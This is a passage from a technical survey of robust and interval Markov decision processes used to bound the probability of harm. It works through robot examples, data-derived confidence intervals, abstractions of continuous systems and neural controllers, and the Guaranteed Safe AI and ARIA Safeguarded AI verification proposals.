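max Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) = Σ uₛₐ(i) · max Σ wᵢ(s′) · V(s′),

where the first sum on the right runs over the factors and the other sums run over the next states. The maximum for each factor does not depend on s or a, so the same distribution is worst everywhere. The theorem concerns discounted rewards. The argument also covers harm without a deadline if every run ends, because the update for harm uses only the values of the next states.

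For the warehouse robot, knowing that oil has the same effect everywhere therefore does not lower the bound. The model can still be less conservative than other rectangular sets. The known weights restrict each one-step distribution, so the hull of a factor-based set can be much smaller than a set of separately estimated intervals. Engineers can get the same benefit by working with that hull directly, which also makes the bound time consistent.

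The two-leg robot does not fit this model, because p appears in two different distributions. On the first leg the next state is the checkpoint or a harmless fall, and on the second it is a safe delivery or a harmful fall. Sharing p between them would require the sets of possible factors to depend on each other, which the model does not allow.

Grand-Clément proves that if rewards can depend on the next state, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard with only one factor. OpenAI's ChatGPT found the proof, which reduces finding a large group of mutually connected points in a network to evaluating a policy.

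Grand-Clément, Si and Wang found the same equivalence for several other non-rectangular sets that ordinary dynamic programming can handle. This explains why the methods that tighten the bound must add something to ordinary dynamic programming, such as a counter in the state or a separate calculation for each part of the interval.

### Lists of candidate models

Sometimes engineers can list all the plausible models, for example one for each type of gripper a supplier might have installed. A multi-environment MDP represents this case with a finite list of transition functions, one of which applies for the whole run.

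The highest harm probability on the list can be far below the rectangular bound. Suppose the two-leg robot has either a weak gripper with p = 0.1 or a strong one with p = 0.9. The harm probability of continuing is 0.09 in both cases, but the hull gives a bound of 0.81. The bound of 0.09 is guaranteed only if the list is complete. If there is a third type with p = 0.5, the harm probability can be 0.25.

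Analysing each model separately is too slow if the list contains millions of them, as it can for a system with many optional components. Software can then treat the list much as parameter lifting treats an interval. It first computes a bound by letting nature choose a model separately in each state. If the bound is too high, it splits the list into smaller groups and repeats the calculation for each.

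*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to analyse millions of Markov chains at once, computing conditional probabilities such as the probability of harm given what a sensor has reported. These are harder to bound because nature influences both the harm and the evidence. For the two-leg robot, the highest probability of harm given that it reaches the checkpoint is 0.90. Dividing the highest probability of harm (0.25) by the highest probability of reaching the checkpoint (0.9) wrongly gives 0.28, because the two maxima occur at different values of p.

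Češka and colleagues avoid this error by testing one threshold λ at a time. They check whether the joint probability of harm and the evidence exceeds λ times the probability of the evidence in any model. For the robot, p(1 − p) exceeds λp for some allowed p exactly when λ is below 0.9, so the test finds the correct bound. On their benchmarks, this was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the previous standard method.

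A list of models leads to the same time inconsistency as a shared parameter. With the two types of gripper, the robot still plans to continue but then prefers to abort at the checkpoint.

### Guarantees from sampled models

If engineers can sample models at random from a population, they can bound the harm probability for most of that population without listing every model. Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues introduced these scenario-based guarantees for MDPs with uncertain parameters in 2020.

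Suppose a company has a large fleet of two-leg robots, each with its own value of p. The engineers choose N robots at random, measure their grips, compute each one's harm probability under the same policy, and record the highest, h. The chance that the sample contains none of the most dangerous 1% of robots is 0.99ᴺ. This is just under 1% for N = 459, so the engineers can then be 99% confident that at most 1% of the fleet has a harm probability above h. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 and the robots always continue, h will almost certainly lie between 0.2499 and 0.25.

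The required sample size does not grow with the number of states or parameters, so this method works for models with too many parameters to split. Each sampled model takes one ordinary calculation. But the sample must come from the population in which the policy will run, and the guarantee does not limit the harm probability for the remaining 1%. For a robot chosen at random from the fleet, the overall harm probability is at most h + 0.01, again with 99% confidence.

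These guarantees are not time consistent either. If the values of p are spread evenly across the fleet, then at the start, all but 1% of the robots have a harm probability of at most 0.25 if they continue and 0.27 if they abort. Among the robots that reach the checkpoint, those bounds rise to 0.87 and 0.30, even though robots with strong grips are more likely to get there.

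## 2014 to 2026: intervals estimated from data

Engineers can estimate the intervals of an interval MDP from recorded transitions instead of expert judgement. They count how often each action led to each outcome, turn the counts into confidence intervals and solve the resulting model as before. The bound then holds only with a stated confidence, because the recorded transitions may be unrepresentative.

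### From counts to a bound

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each state and action, count the number of uses N and the number of times k that each next state followed.
2. Choose a total error δ and divide it among the unknown probabilities. If there are M of them, each gets δ/M.
3. For each probability, compute an interval from k and N that misses the true value with probability at most δ/M, whatever the true value is.
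4. Solve the interval MDP.

The chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the uncertainty set therefore contains the true transition function. Write h(π) for the true harm probability of a policy π, and B(π) for the computed upper harm probability. Then

Pr(h(π) ≤ B(π) for every policy π) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the data. Because the statement covers all policies at once, engineers may use the same data to choose a policy and to bound its harm.

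B(π) bounds the probability that the robot causes harm, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the procedure gives a valid bound. Suppose a company runs a robot only if its bound is at most λ. The chance that the company approves the robot and a given run then causes harm is at most λ + δ. With δ = 0.01, lowering λ to one in a million achieves little, because the 1% chance of misleading data remains.

The confidence also does not measure the share of approved designs that are safe. If a company tests 1,000 designs that all exceed λ, about ten may pass by luck, and every design it approves is unsafe.

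### How much data the robot needs

The delivery robot has eight unknown probabilities: three each for fast and slow, and two for recovery. With a total error of 0.01, each interval may miss with probability 0.00125. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual choice in this literature, gives an interval of k/N ± c with

c = √(ln(2/0.00125) / 2N).

For 10,000 uses of an action, the half-width c is about 0.019. If the true probabilities are the midpoints of the robot's original table and the observed frequencies match them exactly, slow leads directly to a collision in 75 of its 10,000 uses. The half-width is more than twice that frequency of 0.0075. Reducing it to 0.0025 takes about 590,000 uses of each action.

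Hoeffding's half-width is the same for rare and common events, although the frequency of a rare event varies much less from sample to sample. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the largest probability at which a count as low as the observed one would still have a chance of half the allowed error, and its lower end follows in the same way. For 75 collisions in 10,000 uses, it runs from about 0.0050 to 0.0107. The two methods give these bounds for the robot:

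| Intervals from 10,000 uses per action | Direct collision, slow | Upper harm, fast | Upper harm, slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.0267 | 6.58% | 7.25% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0050 to 0.0107 | 4.91% | 5.14% |
| true values | 0.0075 | 4.05% | 4.19% |

With Clopper-Pearson, about 16,000 uses of slow bring the upper limit on the probability of a direct collision within 0.0025 of the observed frequency, compared with 590,000 for Hoeffding. The advantage grows as harm gets rarer. After 10,000 uses without a collision, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.00074, while Hoeffding's is still 0.019. But even with Clopper-Pearson, it takes 7.4 million uses without a collision to get the limit below one in a million. Increasing confidence takes much less extra data than increasing precision. For the same Hoeffding half-width, reducing the total error from 0.01 to one in a million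 takes only 2.2 times as much data.

The robot's data set contains 1,275 collisions, most of them during recovery. Few companies would collect such data with real robots near people. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, state that their methods assume permission to sample any part of the system, including unsafe states. The samples therefore often come from a simulator, and the bound then applies to the simulator rather than the real system.

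### Testing whole runs instead

Engineers who already have a policy can bound its probability of harm without a model by running it many times and counting the harmful runs. If the robot always goes slow, about 419 of 10,000 runs end in a collision. With an error probability of 0.01, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 4.73%, which is lower than the interval model's 5.14% and needs less data. This method applies the whole error probability to one estimate and doesn't have to combine several worst cases.

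A model is worthwhile when there are many policies to compare, because each recorded transition helps evaluate every policy that takes the same action in the same state. Twenty states with two actions each allow about a million deterministic stationary policies, far too many to test one by one.

### From astronomical sample counts to practical ones

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a property from sampled runs. Its results are probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within a stated distance of the true value. Early methods for systems with actions covered only discounted rewards or a limited number of steps. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gave the first PAC method for estimating the probability of reaching a state in a general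 MDP with no limit on the number of steps.

For each state and action, their algorithm stores only an upper and a lower value, not estimates of the transition probabilities. It updates these values after a fixed number of visits by averaging the values of the states that followed. The 2014 experiments tested only a companion algorithm for known probabilities. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, later calculated that the sampling version would need about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update on a model with 272 states, far more than any computer could run.

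In *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, a much longer version of the 2014 paper, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) corrected several errors in the original, whose proofs were for slightly different algorithms from the ones printed. They say the sampling method's main contribution is to show that such a guarantee is possible at all.

Ashok and colleagues made the approach practical by keeping counts of the observed transitions and estimating each transition's probability from them. Suppose an action leads either to harm or to safety, and one of five tries ends in harm. The estimated probability of safety is 0.8, and with an error probability of 0.1 per transition, the interval's half-width is 0.48. The probability of safety is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of harm is at most 0.68. After 500 tries, the half-width is below 0.05.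 The 2014 method would need more than a billion steps for its first update on the same example.

The algorithm alternates between sampling and solving the model, and stops when the bounds are close enough. Each time it solves the model, there is another chance that the data are unrepresentative, so it allows an error probability of δ/2 the first time, δ/4 the second, δ/8 the third, and so on. The total stays below δ however long the algorithm runs. Engineers who keep collecting data until the bound meets their limit need a similar correction, or their real confidence is lower than the one they report.

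Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm on 16 benchmark problems for 30 minutes each. When they gave the algorithm the number of possible next states for each action, the gap between the lower and upper bounds fell below 0.01 on 15 of the problems. When they gave it only a lower limit on the smallest transition probability, the gap fell below 0.1 on six problems and did not shrink on five.

*What Are the Odds?* improves the statistics without changing the rest of the procedure. Its survey recommends Clopper-Pearson for probabilities near 0 or 1 and a corrected version of the Wilson score interval for those near one half. In a worst-case count across the benchmarks, which assumes frequencies of one half, either change reduces the number of samples by a factor of only about 1.3. The larger savings come from not estimating what the answer does not depend on:

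- If an action has two possible outcomes, one interval determines the other. The robot then needs seven intervals instead of eight.
- States from which the outcome is already certain need no estimates.
- If a state has only one way in, the software can estimate the probability of passing through it in one step, instead of multiplying two uncertain numbers.

Meggendorfer and colleagues compared all the improvements together with the older method, which uses Hoeffding's inequality and divides the error equally. The table shows how many runs each needed for the same gap between the bounds, with δ = 0.1:

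| Benchmark and event | Gap between bounds | Runs, older method | Runs, improved method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pacman, crash | 0.172 | 1,560 | 99 |
| zeroconf, deadline | 0.042 | 61,140 | 455 |
| firewire, deadline | 0.075 | 56,160 | 24,732 |
| wireless network, deadline | 0.914 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 |

The last row shows that the older method can scale poorly. After almost 2.5 million runs, it had ruled out less than a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The run counts for the improved method are slightly optimistic, because the experiment kept adding runs until the gap was small enough and did not divide the allowed probability of error among the repeated checks of the gap.

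### Intervals that shrink faster than the error

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a different kind of interval, which treats prior knowledge as imaginary earlier observations. If the current interval runs from l to u and has the weight of m observations, new data change it to

l′ = (m·l + k) / (m + N) and u′ = (m·u + k) / (m + N).

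If an observed frequency falls outside the current interval, the method gives the old interval less weight, so the new one can be wider. Engineers can compute a robust policy from the current intervals at any time. On all the test problems, including avoiding a collision between two aircraft, this method found the best policy sooner than a method using Hoeffding intervals and an established reinforcement learning algorithm. The computed values were usually, but not always, on the safe side of the true ones.

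However, these intervals do not come with a confidence level. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that the learned model is not guaranteed to include the true one, but reports that the intervals were tighter than the alternatives and sound in experiments.

In the robot example, the paper's starting values (an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 with a weight of 10) and 75 collisions in 10,000 uses give an interval from 0.0075 to 0.0085. If the true probability is 0.0075, the upper end of such an interval falls below it in about 13% of data sets of this size, and in about 46% of data sets with a million uses. With N uses, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N but the sampling error only in proportion to 1/√N, so more data make the interval less likely to contain the true probability. The method is a good way to find policies, but a bound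 on harm should come from intervals with a proven error probability.

The Hoeffding formula printed in the 2022 paper is wrong because it divides the half-width, rather than the error probability, among the transitions. For the robot, it would give a half-width of 0.002 instead of 0.019, which is far too narrow for the stated guarantee.

### Pooling data for shared parameters

If several transitions depend on the same unknown probability, engineers can pool their data. Suppose they test the two-leg robot's grip 1,000 times on each leg, and it holds in half the tests on each. With a total error of 0.01 and separate Hoeffding intervals, the upper bound on the probability of harm from continuing over the walkway is 30.8%. If p is the same for both legs, the 2,000 tests give one interval for p, from 0.464 to 0.536, and the harm probability p(1 − p) is at most 25%.

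Pooling is dangerous if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the grip holds with probability 0.9 on the first leg and 0.1 on the second. The pooled frequency is still one half and the bound still 25%, but the true harm probability is 81%. Here the separate counts, about 900 and 100, would make the mistake obvious.

### When the statistical assumptions fail

The confidence level depends on assumptions that the intervals themselves cannot check.

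Suilen and colleagues rely on the Markov property to treat each use of an action as an independent experiment. Suppose the engineers collect their 10,000 samples over 100 days, and the condition of the floor each day determines the outcome of all 100 trials that day. They then have only 100 independent observations, so the correct half-width is 0.19 instead of 0.019, and the bound they report can easily be too low.

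A model can also give a wrong bound when every interval is correct, if its state omits a variable that affects several steps. Suppose a machine makes three attempts to detect a person in each run and causes harm if all three fail. Engineers test one attempt in each of 10,000 runs, find that 10% fail, and compute an upper limit of 10.8% per attempt. The model multiplies the limits for the three attempts and gives a harm probability of at most 0.13%. But if the failures come from a dirty lens that blinds the machine for the whole run, all three attempts fail together and the true harm probability is about 10%. Adding the lens to the state would fix the model, but only if someone thinks of it. Counting harmful runs would reveal the problem even if nobody knew about the lens, because that test only requires the runs to be independent and representative.

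Intervals estimated from data are reliable only if the states are recorded correctly. If some collisions are recorded as deliveries, the estimated collision probability is too low, and more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The interval model assumes a complete list of next states. Suppose an action has an unlisted harmful outcome with a probability of 0.0001. There is a 37% chance that this outcome never occurs in 10,000 uses, in which case the model leaves it out. Yet a machine that performs the action 10,000 times a year has a 63% chance of coming to harm this way within a year. When the list may be incomplete, Ashok and colleagues offer a safer calculation that uses only the lower limits of the known transitions and treats all the remaining probability as leading to the worst outcome. For the robot that always goes fast, this raises the Hoeffding bound from 6.58%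 to 8.16%, and the new bound holds whatever the unlisted outcomes are.

The bound relies on stable dynamics. If the brakes wear out after the engineers have collected their data, the true probabilities can leave the intervals while the bound stays the same. Adding new data to the old counts helps only slowly, because the old counts outweigh the new ones for a long time.

Suilen and colleagues address drift by limiting the weight of past data. In their experiment, an agent moves along a chain of 30 states, and the probabilities of its two main actions swap after 100 to 100,000 runs. Only their method, with this limit, found the best policy both before and after the swap, and lowering the limit made it adapt faster. They left out Hoeffding intervals because the PAC guarantee is meaningless once the distribution changes.

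Another approach is to add a margin for future change around the estimated model. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) calculates how many samples are enough to find a policy that is nearly optimal for the resulting set of models, measured by long-run average reward. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many samples. The estimate also grows with the inverse square of the smallest transition probability, so rare transitions again require many samples. The user must choose the size of the margin in advance, because data from before a change can be used to estimate the uncertainty in the old probabilities but not how far they will move.

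## 2015 to 2026: interval models of continuous systems and neural controllers

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no finite table can list all its states. Engineers can still use an interval MDP by dividing these values into cells and treating each cell as one state. Researchers call such a model a finite abstraction. As with the grouped states of Dean and colleagues, it requires intervals even if the engineers know the dynamics exactly. In 2015, Morteza Lahijanian, Sean Andersson and Calin Belta published a framework that, according to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), turns systems without control choices into interval Markov chains and systems that switch between several modes into interval MDPs.

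### Building the finite model

The construction has five steps:

1. Choose a bounded region of the state space and cut it into cells, so that each cell is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe.
2. Choose a finite list of actions, such as a few motor settings.
3. For each cell, action and next cell, calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving from any point of the first cell into the next one.
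4. Add an unsafe state for everything outside the region. The model does not track the system there, so counting an exit as harm keeps the bound valid.
5. Solve the interval MDP. The real controller then measures the current state, looks up its cell and applies the action that the policy assigns to that cell.

Suppose x is a robot's distance in metres from the middle of a path. At each step, a fixed controller moves the robot a fifth of the way back to the middle, so its next position is 0.8x plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Harm occurs when x is 2 or more.

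At x = 1, the lower end of the cell from 1 to 1.5, the next position is 0.8 on average, so harm requires noise of at least 1.2, or 2.4 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.008. At x = 1.5, harm requires only 1.6 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.055. The harm probability rises steadily between these points, so the cell's interval is [0.008, 0.055]. Cutting the cell in half at 1.25, where the harm probability is 0.023, gives the intervals [0.008, 0.023] and [0.023, 0.055].

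For a single step, 0.055 is the exact worst case in the cell. Over two steps, the bound is higher than the true worst case, which is 8.9% and occurs when the system starts at 1.5. With cells of width 0.5, the interval model gives an upper bound of 12.4% on the probability of harm from the cell between 1 and 1.5. With cells of width 0.25, the bound falls to 10.4%.

Finer cells require much more computation when the system has many variables. If six variables each range from −2 to 2, cells of width 0.5 divide each range into eight parts, which gives 8⁶, or 262,144, cells. Halving the width raises the number to 16.8 million. The number of transitions can grow with the square of the number of cells.

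### Why the bound carries over

Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, prove a general version of the theorem that connects the two models. For any policy of the interval MDP, the probability that the real system satisfies a requirement lies between the lowest and highest probabilities in the interval model. For harm, this means

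lower harm probability ≤ true harm probability ≤ upper harm probability.

The theorem requires three conditions:

- The starting distribution over cells matches the real one.
- All points in a cell have the same label, such as safe or unsafe.
- For every point in a cell and every action, the real distribution over next cells belongs to the interval MDP's uncertainty set.

Riccardi and colleagues also assume that the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution, so if gusts of wind last several steps, the state has to include the wind. Cells with straight edges cannot match a round obstacle exactly, but engineers can count every cell that touches it as unsafe and accept a higher bound on the probability of harm.

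We can prove the upper bound by induction. Let Uₙ(s) be the upper probability of harm within n steps from cell s, and hₙ(x) the true probability from a point x in s. For n = 0, correct labels guarantee that h₀(x) ≤ U₀(s). Now suppose that hₙ never exceeds Uₙ. If the system moves from x to cell s′ with probability pₓ(s′), then

hₙ₊₁(x) ≤ Σ pₓ(s′) · Uₙ(s′) ≤ max_p Σ p(s′) · Uₙ(s′) = Uₙ₊₁(s).

The first inequality replaces the point where the system lands with the worst point in the same cell. The second holds because pₓ is one of the distributions that nature may choose. Either inequality can make the bound too high.

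The first inequality explains the excess in the robot example. From 1.5, the robot lands between 1.5 and 2 with probability 0.22. The interval model then uses the worst position in that cell, near 2, where the next step causes harm with probability 0.21, compared with 0.055 at 1.5.

An extreme case is the same robot without noise. From 1.5 it moves to 1.2 and then to 0.96, so it leaves the cell between 1 and 1.5 after two steps. In a single step, the robot stays in the cell if it starts at 1.5 but leaves if it starts at 1, so the interval for the probability of staying runs from 0 to 1. Nature can therefore keep the robot there forever by choosing 1 at every step, even if it must use the same transition function for the whole run.

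At the second inequality, nature can combine probabilities from different points. Suppose the noisy robot also causes harm at −2 or less, and consider a wide cell from −1 to 1. The probability of harm on the right is highest at x = 1, and the probability of harm on the left is highest at x = −1, reaching 0.8% in each case. No position has a total probability of harm above 0.8%, but a model with a separate unsafe state on each side gives a bound of 1.6%. Merging the two unsafe states and computing one interval for both removes this excess.

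### Control studies with two to six variables

The following studies compute a lower bound on the probability of success, meaning that the system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe area. One minus this number is an upper bound on the probability of harm, but it also counts runs that stay safe but never reach the goal.

In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) studied a drone in turbulence and a satellite that has to dock with another while avoiding a third. Riccardi and colleagues studied three smaller systems: a double integrator, which is an object whose controller sets its acceleration; a mountain car, which has to climb out of a valley; and a Dubins car, which steers through a plane with obstacles.

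| System | Study | Variables | Cells | Computing time | Guaranteed success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| double integrator | Riccardi and colleagues | 2 | 441 | 7 s | 99.9% |
| mountain car | Riccardi and colleagues | 2 | 50,400 | 12 min | 99.1% |
| Dubins car | Riccardi and colleagues | 3 | 4,400 | 19 s | 99.7% |
| drone | Badings and colleagues | 6 | 25,515 | 1 to 8 min | 75% |
| satellite | Badings and colleagues | 6 | 158,125 | 70 to 80 min | 56% |

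Badings and colleagues avoid the problem of the unknown position within a cell. Each action in their model has a target point, and the controller uses the exact position to calculate the input that would move the system there if there were no noise. If the robot on the path could choose a correction u, so that its next position was 0.8x + u plus noise, it could aim at 0.5 by setting u = 0.5 − 0.8x. The harm probability would then be 0.1% from every point in the cell.

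This works only if the controller can reach the target from every point in the cell. The method also requires exactly known linear dynamics and enough independent controls, although it can group several time steps to get more controls. The noise distribution can be unknown, so the intervals account only for the error in estimating it from samples.

The satellite's full interval MDP has 339 million transitions when built from 3,200 noise samples. With 20,000 samples it has 560 million, and the computer ran out of memory at 64 GB. A variant that merges next states with similar values at each time step solved both versions. With 3,200 samples, it guaranteed a failure probability of at most 44%, while the same controller failed in about 26% of simulations.

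The drone experiment shows why point estimates are risky. An ordinary MDP built from the observed frequencies predicted much higher success rates than the drone achieved in simulation. The interval model's guaranteed success rates were always below the simulated rates, and they reached the required 75% with 3,200 samples.

However, the drone guarantee has no useful overall confidence level. Each interval may miss the true transition probability with probability up to 0.01, and the model has thousands of different intervals, so these allowed errors add up to far more than one. For the satellite, Badings and colleagues reduced the allowed error per interval to about eight in a billion, which gives an overall confidence of 95%.

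Both experiments also assign probability zero to any cell with no samples, so the model can leave out a rare collision. A bound on rare harm should instead use the upper limit for a count of zero, which is positive.

### Leaving some choices to a second controller

An abstraction's policy usually prescribes one control input for each cell. Riccardi and colleagues instead prescribe a small set of inputs, and compute each interval to cover all points in the cell and all inputs in the set. While the system runs, a second controller can choose any input in the set, for example to save energy. The guarantee holds even if this controller uses an inaccurate model.

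For the mountain car, this more than halved a combined measure of tracking error and control effort, and lowered the guaranteed success probability only from 99.1% to 98.7%. But larger sets can greatly weaken the guarantee. The Dubins car's guaranteed probability fell from 99.7% to 99.2% with moderate sets, and to 12.1% when the sets were a third wider in each direction. Building the model with the wider sets also took 42 minutes instead of 31 seconds. Engineers therefore have to recompute the bound whenever they give the second controller more freedom.

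### Learning the dynamics as well

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, assume both the dynamics and the noise are unknown. From n observed transitions, they estimate the probability density of the next state by averaging smooth bumps centred on the data. They use the lowest and highest estimated probabilities in each cell as the ends of the interval.

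They prove that the error in the estimated transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where d is the number of variables. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 512 times as much with six. Their bound on the error in the final probability has two parts:

- The error from the cells is proportional to the number of time steps, the cell size and how sharply the next-state density can change with the current state.
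- The error from the data is proportional to the number of time steps, the number of cells and the error in the transition probabilities.

Smaller cells reduce the first part but increase the second, so they require more data. The result covers only requirements with a time limit.

In examples with two variables and up to 100,000 observations, the estimates approached the results of the true model. With heavy-tailed noise, they were also much more accurate than intervals based on simple counts. Zhang and Soudjani show that the method converges to the right answer as the number of observations grows without limit. But the theorem drops terms that vanish only in that limit, and the intervals include no margin for sampling error, so the upper harm probability computed from a given data set can be too low. Engineers who need a valid bound from limited data have to add a margin.

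### Neural networks as controllers

A neural network that chooses actions is a fixed function, so an abstraction can treat it as part of the system. Edoardo Bacci and David Parker introduced MOSAIC in 2020. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), MOSAIC abstracts the controlled system into an ordinary MDP and looks for starting regions from which the system is safe. This becomes harder when the network chooses actions at random, with probabilities that vary across a cell.

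Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound a neural network's action probabilities with intervals. The network scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities. An action's probability is highest when its score is as high as possible and the other scores are as low as possible. They bound each score over all points in a cell by translating the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the interval for some action is wider than a chosen limit, they split the cell.

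In one test, a network controls a car that starts 3 to 10 metres behind another car and can speed up or slow down. Harm means running into the car in front within seven steps. The cells are rectangles or octagons:

| Cell shape | Widest interval allowed | States | Upper harm probability | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rectangle | 0.50 | 8,395 | 17% | 64 min |
| rectangle | 0.33 | 24,184 | 4.0% | 176 min |
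| octagon | 0.50 | 5,895 | 12% | 52 min |
| octagon | 0.33 | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 min |

The network is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the abstraction. In another test, a network has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Rectangles, with some cells merged to save time, gave an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure. Octagons with the same merging gave a bound of zero, which proves that the network never fails within 20 steps from the tested starting positions. A high upper bound therefore does not by itself show that a network is dangerous.

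These networks have only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and building the abstraction takes most of the time. The guarantees also assume that the model of the surroundings is exact. In the car test, the car in front always drives at 28 metres per second, so the 3.1% bound does not apply if that car brakes.

### Cameras and error rates

A camera image has too many variables to divide into cells. In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system uses a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. Engineers can measure these rates on test images and add confidence intervals.

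Such a table distinguishes harmless errors from dangerous ones. Suppose an aircraft has drifted to the left. If the network reports this correctly, the aircraft returns to the centre. If it reports "centre", the aircraft stays on the left and the network estimates its position again. If it reports "right", the aircraft steers further left and leaves the taxiway. With a 2% chance of "centre" and a 0.2% chance of "right", the probability of leaving the taxiway is 0.002 / 0.98, or 0.2%. Swapping the two error rates keeps the network's accuracy at 97.8% but raises the probability of leaving the taxiway to 0.02 / 0.998, or 2.0%.

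As in the earlier dirty-lens example, the table can't represent errors that persist from one image to the next. If sun glare affects 5% of the test images and causes a dangerous error in 20% of those and none in the others, the average rate is 1%. But an aircraft that taxis into the sun faces a 20% rate at every step.

A measured error rate also violates the third condition of the transfer theorem, which applies to every point in a cell. The rate for "left" is an average over the test images from the left side. Positions near the boundary with "centre" may have a much higher error rate, and the controller may steer the aircraft to those positions. A confidence interval covers the error in estimating the average, but not the variation between positions within the cell. A different airport, bad weather or a deliberately altered marking can change all the rates at once. The bound therefore applies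 only if the aircraft encounters the same mix of images as the test set in each cell.

### Abstraction tools

*StocHy* (2019) presents a tool that builds interval MDPs for systems with a finite number of actions, refines the cells where necessary and computes a policy. The tool can also simulate the system. Badings and colleagues report that it needs an exact noise distribution. On a temperature-control problem, it took 45 minutes, while their own program took 3 to 9 seconds and gave similar guarantees. IMPaCT, by Ben Wooding and Abolfazl Lavaei, builds and solves interval MDPs in parallel on ordinary processors or graphics cards.

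Parallel hardware makes larger models feasible, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) verified models with more than ten continuous variables by computing the exact error of each abstraction for linear systems and including it in the intervals. Tighter intervals let engineers use coarser cells. With ten variables, using two cells per variable instead of ten reduces the total from ten billion to 1,024.

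## 2024 to 2026: interval and robust models for general AI systems

In a language-model agent, a neural network trained on text chooses actions such as running a command or sending a message. Engineers cannot describe the agent's surroundings with a few equations, as they can for a drone or a car. Some researchers still want a bound on the probability of harm before anyone deploys such a system, and they propose using sets of models much like those in a robust MDP. The working systems so far are less ambitious than these proposals.

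### What the guaranteed-safe proposal asks for

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical AI systems provide three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

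In a robust MDP, the uncertainty set is the world model, the unsafe states and a limit λ form the specification, and a sound version of robust value iteration is the verifier. The proposal allows robust MDPs but does not require them, since the world model may be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include more possibilities than the real system has.

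Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure reaches level 9, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Value iteration that stops early does not reach level 9, because its result can be lower than the true probability.

They call for sets most clearly when they discuss people. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them. In the terms of a robust Markov decision process, people then take the role of nature. If the set includes pedestrians who throw themselves in front of a moving robot, the upper bound on the probability of harm may be 100%, so someone has to decide which behaviours to leave out.

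### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has committed £59 million to a programme based on similar ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, requires the probability of harm to stay within a limit set by society for every model in a class, which means that the upper harm probability must be at most λ. The call lists MDPs among the models that a new modelling language should express, and describes credal sets as an "elegant baseline combination" of probability and nondeterminism.

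In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple (2024) proposes an adversarial search for the worst values of the unknowns. His example of a specification counts only harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI system had done nothing. An ordinary MDP does not determine the probability of such harm. Suppose 5% of patients are harmed with an AI system's treatment and 5% without it. The system may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have protected some patients and harmed as many others. The upper harm probability is still a valid bound on the probability of harm caused by the system, but it can be far too high.

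ARIA originally planned to train specialised AI systems to build world models and find proofs, then demonstrate the results on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped selecting a team for the training work because it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of these skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, turned to cybersecurity and made Nora Ammann programme director, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

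In the new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann still aims to extend verification to "imprecise probabilistic models" and plans to finish the programme at the end of 2027. But the first applications are in software security, where a proof usually covers every possible input and needs no transition probabilities. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed a cybersecurity call as still open. The proposal and the two theses set out goals, and none reports an upper harm probability for a general AI system.

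### Learning with incomplete hypotheses

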